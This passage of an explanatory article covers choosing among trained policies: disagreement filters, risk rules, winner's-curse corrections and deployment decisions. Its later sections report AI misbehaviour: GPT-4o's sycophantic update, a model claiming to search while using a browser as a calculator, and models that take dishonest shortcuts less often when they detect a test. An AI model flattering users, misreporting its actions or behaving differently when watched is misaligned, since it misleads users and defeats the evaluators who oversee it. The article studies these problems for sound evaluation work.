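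Amir and colleagues tested the method on policies that had all done well in training. One group balanced a pole on a moving cart, and the new conditions let the cart travel about four times as far from the center of its track. Only 5 of the 16 policies still did well, and the method kept three of them. Another group controlled how fast a computer sends data over the internet. In the new conditions, the computer started by sending up to eight times as much data as the connection could carry, compared with at most 1.5 times in training. Seven of the 16 policies still did well, and the method removed some of them along with all nine bad ones. Most policies were bad in both cases, so the method can succeed without a good majority, as long as the bad policies disagree with each other.

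The verifier was important to these results. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (Amir, Maayan and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the study, replaced it with 1,000 random inputs or a faster approximate search. Both substitutes sometimes missed the largest disagreements and kept bad policies. But verification is slow and works only for some kinds of network. The data-sending policies took 30 numbers as input, whereas a camera image has hundreds of thousands. The method also assumes that each situation has one right response. If a robot can pick up a bottle equally well by the neck or the base, the method may remove a good policy because it chooses the less common grip.

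Errors that all the candidates share are more dangerous, because they look like agreement. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that two networks that each make errors on a fraction ε of inputs can disagree on any fraction between 0 and 2ε, so they can agree perfectly at any error rate. Suppose P, Q and R all trained in a simulator where bottles are unrealistically strong. They will all grip too hard, and the method will remove S, the only policy that wouldn't crush real bottles.

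Shared errors can be very common among language models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging the numerical estimates of 14 or 15 models hardly reduced their bias on three sets of questions, although it would have reduced it by nearly three quarters if the models' errors had been independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models tend to share more of their errors. If that is also true of robot policies, agreement between them will become less informative as the candidates improve.

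These models came from different developers. The policies that Amir and colleagues compared differed only in their random seeds, so they had even more of their training in common. The warehouse company should include candidates trained in different simulators or with different rewards, and use disagreements among them to decide what to test next. It can run all its finalists on pictures of new packaging, without moving the robot, and then run real trials on the items where their planned grips differ most. It should also test a few items where they all agree, since only those trials can reveal an error they share.

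### Combining average performance with risk

Once the company has estimates of both success and risk, it needs a rule for trading one against the other. Three common rules are:

- A *hard limit* excludes every policy whose accident rate is above a fixed value, then picks the one with the highest success rate among the rest.
- A *cost-weighted sum* subtracts the cost of accidents from the value of successful picks.
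- A *worst-case average* looks only at each policy's performance in its worst conditions, for example the worst tenth. RPOSST uses the same kind of average to choose test conditions.

These rules can all disagree with each other and with the plain average, as these four made-up finalists show:

| Policy | Success rate | Accidents per 100,000 picks | Success rate in its worst tenth of conditions |
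|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 100 | 40% |
| B | 83% | 10 | 45% |
| C | 82% | 20 | 60% |
| D | 80% | 1 | 50% |

A has the highest plain average. Only D meets a hard limit of 5 accidents per 100,000. C has the best worst-case average. For the cost-weighted sum, suppose a successful pick earns $1 and an accident costs $100. A is then worth 85 − 10 = 75 cents per pick, B 82, C 80 and D 79.9, so B is best. B remains best for any accident cost between about $22 and $333. Below that range A is best, and above it D is.

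The worst-case average also depends on whether the company looks at the worst conditions or the worst episodes. C does best over the worst tenth of conditions because it handles difficult items well. D does best over the worst 1% of episodes, which contains all the accidents, losing an average of 10 cents per episode compared with $10 for A. Choosing a policy by its worst conditions protects customers with unusually difficult stock, while choosing by its worst episodes protects people near the robot.

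With only 300 accident-free episodes per finalist, the company couldn't fill in the accident column. The upper limit on every policy's accident rate would be 1%, or $1 per pick at $100 per accident, which is more than any of them earns. If the company counted the accident-free records as zero risk in a cost-weighted sum, A would rank first despite being the most dangerous policy. Confirming a hard limit of 5 accidents per 100,000 would take 60,000 accident-free episodes, or 83 days of non-stop running. The worst-tenth column is easier to measure, though with few episodes per condition, bad luck makes each policy look worse there than it is.

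When an accident could injure someone, a hard limit is the most defensible of these rules, because a small gain in speed can't compensate for a large increase in injuries. The company should set the limit before it sees any results. It can use guided searches to reject finalists that clearly exceed the limit, but a search that finds no failures doesn't show that a policy meets it. If the company can't run enough episodes to show that a policy meets the limit, it can make accidents less harmful by slowing the arm near people, or add a *shield*, a separate program that blocks actions known to be unsafe. Either change affects the robot's behavior, so the company has to retest the policy with the change in place.

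## Estimating the winner's performance and deciding whether to deploy it

In the simplest test described earlier, the warehouse company runs each of its 20 candidates 50 times. The winner typically scores 92%, although its true success rate is about 82.6%. Suppose the incumbent's success rate, estimated from thousands of logged picks, is 81%. The company then needs an estimate of the winner's success rate that isn't inflated by luck, and a rule for deciding whether a small advantage justifies switching. The table shows typical results for this winner, using the standard error of 5.7 points calculated earlier for 50 episodes.

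| Method | 95% interval | New episodes | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interval around the top score | 81–100% | 0 | The company picked the policy before testing it |
| Fresh test of the winner | 77–88% | 200 | The new conditions are a fair sample |
| Shrinkage toward the candidates' average | 77–88% | 0 | True rates follow a bell curve of known center and width |
| Interval valid for all 20 candidates at once | 75–100% | 0 | The list of candidates is complete |
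| Interval that conditions on the win (runner-up at 90%) | 33–100% | 0 | Errors are normal and of known size |

The ordinary interval is the least reliable of these. In the warehouse model, the winner's true rate lies outside it about 30% of the time instead of 5%.

### Testing the winner again

The most direct method is to ignore the winner's old score and run the winner again on the reserved final test set, as in Hu and Tang's 64-item audit. The estimate is unbiased however many candidates there were. For a true rate of 82.6% and 200 episodes, the 95% margin is

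$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.826\times0.174}{200}}\approx 0.053$$

so the test places the winner within about 5 points.

Reserving these episodes makes the chosen policy only slightly worse, as calculated earlier. Berman and colleagues give a formula for the cost when there are two policies whose true rates differ by Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}]=\Delta\;\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\text{SE}}\right)$$

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below x. For rates of 83% and 80%, with 50 episodes per policy, the expected regret is about 1.05 points. If the tester holds back half the episodes, it rises to 1.18.

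*Cross-fitting* is meant to avoid even this drawback. The tester splits the data in half, picks a winner on each half, scores it on the other half, and averages the two scores. In Berman and colleagues' simulations, this had the least bias when the options were equal or nearly equal. But the tester may pick a different policy on each half, and each choice uses only half the data. In the warehouse, the cross-fitting estimate would average about 82.0%, slightly below the 82.6% of the policy that the company picks with all 50 episodes.

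### Shrinking scores toward the average

The reliability ratio introduced earlier also gives a correction that needs no new episodes. The tester keeps only the share of each candidate's lead over the average that is likely to be real:

$$\tilde J_k=\mu+\frac{s^2}{s^2+e_k^2}\,\bigl(\hat J_k-\mu\bigr)$$

As before, μ and s are the mean and spread of the candidates' true rates, and e_k is the standard error of candidate k's score. If every candidate has run the same number of episodes, shrinkage lowers the top scores without changing the order. With unequal numbers it can reverse a ranking, as in this example with a mean of 80% and a spread of 3 points:

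| Policy | Episodes | Score | Standard error | Share of lead kept | Shrunk estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 20 | 90% | 8.9 points | 0.10 | 81.0% |
| N | 200 | 87% | 2.8 points | 0.53 | 83.7% |

M has the higher score, but N is probably the better policy.

For the winner, which scored 92% in 50 episodes, the shrunk estimate is 82.6% with a margin of about 5 points, as accurate as a fresh test of 200 episodes. That accuracy depends on assuming that the candidates' rates follow a bell curve with known mean μ and standard deviation s, and s is hard to estimate from only 20 candidates. The variance of the scores is about 41 squared percentage points, of which 32 comes from noise and 9 from real differences between candidates. But a variance estimated from 20 scores is typically off by 13, which is more than the 9 we need to detect. About a quarter of the time, the scores will vary no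 more than expected from noise alone, and the method will then give all 20 candidates the same estimate.

Shrinkage also underestimates a policy that is truly exceptional. If a candidate's true success rate were 95% and it scored 95%, the formula would reduce its estimate to 83.3%. Berman and colleagues note this weakness, but on data modeled on a commercial testing platform, shrinkage had the smallest typical error of the methods they compared. The company can sensibly use it to choose which policy to test again, then combine the shrunken estimate with the new result. If the bell curve is right, 200 new episodes narrow the margin to less than 4 points.

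### Intervals that allow for selection

A company with no episodes left can widen the winner's interval to allow for the choice. The oldest way is to use *simultaneous* intervals. With the *Bonferroni correction*, the tester splits the 5% error allowance evenly among the 20 candidates, as in the earlier comparisons with the incumbent, and gives each a 99.75% interval. The winner's interval is then correct at least 95% of the time, whichever candidate wins. The correction works even if the candidates' errors are related, but the interval extends 17.1 points either side of the score instead of 11.1. The tester also has to count every policy that could have won, including any checkpoint that someone discarded after a glance at its score.

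*A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) reviews the alternatives and proposes a new one. *Conditional* intervals use the fact that the winner must have beaten the runner-up. If the runner-up scored 90%, the winner's possible scores follow a bell curve with everything below 90% cut off, and the interval contains the true rates for which the winner's score of 92% would be an ordinary result. For the warehouse winner, the central estimate is excellent, at 82.3%, but the interval runs from 33% to 100%. A much weaker policy would also score just above the cut-off on the rare occasions when it won, so the data can't rule such a policy out. A *hybrid* method prevents these extremes by combining the conditional interval with a very wide simultaneous one. In this example, its lower end couldn't fall below about 71%. Both methods require normally distributed errors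 whose size is known or can be estimated.

Zrnic and Fithian's *zoom correction* starts from the simultaneous interval and narrows it when most candidates had no real chance of winning. In its simpler form, the program computes the Bonferroni radius r for all the candidates. If the lowest-scoring candidate trails the winner by more than 4r, the program removes it, deducts a tiny amount from the 5% error allowance, and recalculates r for the rest. It repeats this until the lowest-scoring remaining candidate is within 4r of the winner. For the upper end of the interval, the threshold is 2r instead of 4r.

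Suppose 17 of 20 candidates failed in training and score about 40%, while the other three score 85% to 88%. With 200 episodes each, r starts at 8.6 points, and the 17 failures trail the best candidate by 48 points, which is more than 4r. The program removes them all and corrects for only the remaining three, which reduces r to 6.8 points, compared with 5.5 for an ordinary interval. Unlike the hybrid method, the zoom correction does not require a normal distribution and has no settings to tune. It approaches the ordinary interval when one candidate scores far above the rest.

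It doesn't help with the 20 warehouse candidates. With 50 episodes each, r is 17.1 points, so a candidate would have to trail by more than 68 points before the program removed it. The same calculation shows that the candidates within 2r of the top score include the truly best policy at least 95% of the time. Here 2r is about 34 points, so that list would normally include all 20.

Simultaneous intervals and the zoom correction are most useful when retesting is impossible, for example when the only data come from old logs or a finished competition. When the company can run the winner again, 200 new episodes give a much narrower interval with fewer assumptions.

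### When the benchmark guided the search

Developers of language-model systems often use the same benchmark to generate candidates and to compare them, as in Hu and Tang's experiments with written instructions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) proposes a method for this situation called SIREN. After the search ends, the tester freezes a shortlist of candidates and randomly divides questions that the search never used into two halves, repeating the division ten times. Each time, the candidates' scores on one half determine their weights, which are then applied to their scores on the other half. SIREN averages the ten results and calculates an interval that allows for chance in both halves.

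The experiments covered 11 open language models, four search budgets, two search methods and two subjects from the MMLU-Pro exam. The table shows how many percentage points each of three ways of reporting was from the researchers' reference value. The "retested winner" figure takes the candidate that scored highest on one half of the questions and uses its score on the other half, averaged over the ten divisions.

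| Subject and search method | Top score | Retested winner | SIREN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | +2.25 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy (an automatic tuning tool) | +1.43 | +0.67 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +1.17 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | +0.08 | −0.20 |

These figures make SIREN look better than it is for someone choosing a single winner. SIREN weights each candidate in proportion to e raised to the power of its score. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a candidate that leads by 10 percentage points gets only 11% more weight. The reference value uses the same weights, so it is close to the average of the whole shortlist. For the warehouse candidates, SIREN would give about 80.1%, but the policy the company would deploy has a true rate of 82.6%. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that part of the difference in the table comes from the choice of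 reference. The gap between the first two columns is a better measure of the winner's curse in their data, and it is only 0.7 to 0.9 points.

The choice of reference also affects the paper's claim that ordinary reporting changes deployment decisions. In one mathematics comparison, the model Yi-1.5 scored 19.6% with its default instructions and 21.4% with the best new ones. The paper marks this improvement as false because the reference value, 19.3%, was below the default score. But the winner scored 21.1% when retested, so a company that deployed it would probably have gained. SIREN suits someone who wants to compare whole search procedures. Lowering its temperature setting would concentrate the weights on the winner, but the intervals become less reliable as the choice approaches strict winner-takes-all.

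### Does a replacement have to prove that it is better?

The estimates are 82.6% for the winner and 81% for the incumbent. The company could deploy the winner because it is probably better, or keep the incumbent until someone proves that the winner is better. Berman and colleagues associate the second approach with a *champion-challenger* test, in which people have already refined the existing option, most proposed changes do nothing, and the owner wants high confidence before switching. They associate the first with a *pick-the-best* test, which has no default. Requiring statistical significance there makes no sense because the owner has to deploy something.

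Showing that one policy is better takes many test episodes when the gap is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 82.6% and 81%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the company needs about 9,100 episodes per policy, or 25 days of non-stop running for the two combined. If it tests both policies under the same conditions, where their results might differ 13% of the time, it still needs about 4,000 per policy. If the company requires a statistically significant difference after a fresh test of 200 episodes, it will reject the better policy about 85% of the time.

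The case for deploying the policy with the higher expected performance rests on what each mistake costs. If the shrunk estimate is right, there is a 27% chance that the winner is worse than the incumbent. Suppose four robots make a million picks a year and each success earns $1. Switching would then gain $16,000 a year on average. Knowing the winner's true success rate exactly would let the company avoid switching when the winner is worse, which would be worth about $4,400 a year. The 25 days of testing needed for proof would forgo about $15,000 of one robot's earnings, more than three years' worth of the losses it could prevent. Insisting on 95% certainty treats a mistaken switch as 19 times as bad as an equally large missed improvement, which seems hard to justify for dropped boxes.

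This argument assumes that the estimates aren't inflated. A company that compared the winner's raw score with 81% would switch for almost any winner, so requiring statistical significance would give it a crude substitute for shrinkage. The requirement also protects against people who benefit from a launch and choose the most flattering estimate.

*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, which studies single decisions evaluated by reweighting logged data, shows that the policy most likely to pass a significance test stays close to the incumbent and makes a small improvement with high confidence. Beyond that point, any increase in the expected gain makes significance less likely. Similarly, in the warehouse, a candidate that differs from the incumbent only in how it handles bottles might disagree with it in 3% of conditions, and proving a 1.6-point gain would then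 take about 900 shared conditions instead of 4,000. A company that always requires proof will therefore tend to adopt cautious changes and miss larger ones. The paper also points out that statistical corrections fix the estimate without improving a weak policy.

A company needs stronger evidence for a new policy when switching is expensive, hard to reverse or potentially dangerous. If new safety certificates and staff training cost $20,000, an expected gain of $16,000 in the first year doesn't cover them, so the company should switch only if it will use the policy long enough to recover the cost. If it can't go back, for instance because it must remove the old grippers, it has a reason to wait, since it can still switch later. If a bad policy could injure someone, the average success rate is the wrong measure for comparing policies, and the company should first apply the risk limit it set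 in advance.

If the change is reversible, the company can often settle for evidence that the winner isn't much worse, say that its rate isn't below 76%. If the winner's true rate is 82.6%, a test of a little over 200 episodes has an 80% chance of showing this. The fresh test can then both estimate the winner's performance and protect against a serious mistake.

### The GPT-4o update that passed its tests

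All these methods estimate the average of whatever the test measures. If the score leaves out something important, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the omission. OpenAI encountered this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*: it flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

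OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company reviewed a model update before launching it. The update generally did well on the standard test sets, including those for behavior. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could block a launch. The company followed the measurements rather than the testers' impressions and launched the update.

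The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's system prompt. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI explained that several changes had each looked beneficial when tested separately but were harmful together. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't allowed for how people's use of the model changes over time. User approval was thus part of both the training reward and the launch test. A second sample of users would probably have liked the update too, so a held-out test of approval would also have favored deploying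 it.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some worried more about tone and style. The Decoder, a technology news site, summarizes a New York Times report that the team responsible for the model's tone had called the version too sycophantic. By this account, the version won the A/B test because users returned more often, and management approved it to prioritize engagement. In both accounts, decision-makers set aside a warning from people who had used the model and relied on quantitative results instead.

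OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behavior problems even when A/B tests look good. That is reasonable, but one case in which the testers were right doesn't show how often such impressions are right. A company that stopped every release that made somebody uneasy would lose many good policies. It would do better to measure the suspected problem before deciding. Here, OpenAI could have had people grade a few hundred answers from the old and new versions for flattery.

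### When real use differs from the test

Conditions can also change between the test and actual use. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI tries to forecast its language models' behavior in actual use by replaying real conversations. A program takes recent conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the candidate model write the next reply. Graders then count how often the candidate misbehaves.

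The full paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares these forecasts with what happened after release. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the real rates. Across several models, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. When the rate of a kind of misbehavior changed by at least half, the forecast got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts. But over all 20 kinds, the forecasts were no better on average than assuming the rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

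The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while telling the user that it is searching. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real product rather than to changes in what users asked. With a perfect replay system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The warehouse company could likewise record a forecast before deployment and check it afterwards. If it forecasts 83% from its fresh test and the robots then achieve 75%, it has learned that its test conditions are unrepresentative, and it should correct them before choosing the next policy.

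### Policies that recognize a test

A language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. The chance that a model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. Within each company's models, the newest did best. Realistic material makes detection harder. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 labeled traditional tests as tests almost every time, but gave that label to only 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones.

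Recognizing a test matters only if the model then acts differently, and the evidence on that is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on their behavior. It also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment because the model seemed to recognize the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that six OpenAI models behaved less safely in safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Correctly describing the test's purpose to the model improved its results, while an incorrect description worsened them.

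A newer model took a dishonest shortcut less often when told it was being tested. In November 2026, peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting dishonest shortcut (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57% and 53%. This was a quick experiment with one environment, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

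Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, found signs in 43% of transcripts that awareness of being tested had shaped one of the model's choices. Correcting the score for this would require knowing whether those choices became better or worse, and by how much. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic didn't report either.

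This error differs between candidates, so it can change which one scores best. Suppose one model cheats in 10% of runs everywhere, while another cheats in 34% of real runs and 7% of tests. The tester will pick the second, and a larger held-out test will lead to the same choice. Selecting the highest score favors models that recognize tests, just as it favors robot policies that exploit a simulator. Testers can reduce the problem by using real tasks wherever possible and by running each candidate with and without cues that it is in a test. If a candidate's behavior changes a lot between the two, it shouldn't be chosen on its test score alone.

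### Limited release as a further test

In a *limited release*, the company gives the new policy a small share of real work while the incumbent does the rest. This tests the policy under real conditions, including any that nobody thought to put in the test pool. A program should assign each order to a policy at random, so that both handle a similar mix of goods over the same weeks.

Suppose the winner gets 5% of the warehouse's million picks a year, or about 137 a day. Because the incumbent makes 19 times as many picks, the company can measure its success rate accurately and needs only about 4,700 picks from the winner for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.6-point advantage. The trial would take about five weeks and earn money throughout. If the winner succeeded only 76% of the time, the company would lose about 235 picks compared with using the incumbent, a small enough loss to remove much of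 the dispute over proof.

A policy that causes an accident once in every 1,000 picks would cause about five during the trial, involving real people and stock. A limited release therefore can't replace the earlier search for rare failures, and the policy has to meet the company's risk limit before the release starts.

The company should write down its stopping limits before the first order, because a team that has already launched a policy will explain away bad results. A limit on the success rate must also remain valid when the team checks it constantly, so the company can use the multiplying evidence from sequential tests. Say the company will stop if the winner's true rate appears to be below 76%. The evidence again starts at 1, and the trial ends if it reaches 20. Each failure multiplies it by 0.34/0.24, or about 1.42, and each success multiplies it by 0.66/0.76, or about 0.87. The chance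 of stopping a policy whose true rate is 76% or higher is then at most 5%. If the true rate is 66%, the evidence reaches 20 after about 120 picks on average, which is less than a day of the trial. These multipliers are suited to detecting a large drop. A policy at 72% might run for weeks without triggering the rule, so the company also needs a comparison at the end of the trial.

The limits should cover more than the main score. OpenAI's A/B test was a limited release, and it missed the sycophancy because it measured whether users liked the model. The warehouse trial might end after a stated number of damaged goods, near misses or worker complaints, with a separate limit for each. The trial must also last long enough for slow effects to appear, such as wear on the grippers. OpenAI now plans to let some users volunteer to try early versions and comment on them. This may reveal problems, but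 volunteers aren't a random sample, so their reactions can't show how common a problem will be.

Someone must have the authority to end the trial without a meeting, and the incumbent must stay ready to take over. While the new policy handles 5% of orders, the company can restore the incumbent within minutes. If the trial goes well, the share can rise to 25% and then to 100%, with the same limits at each step.
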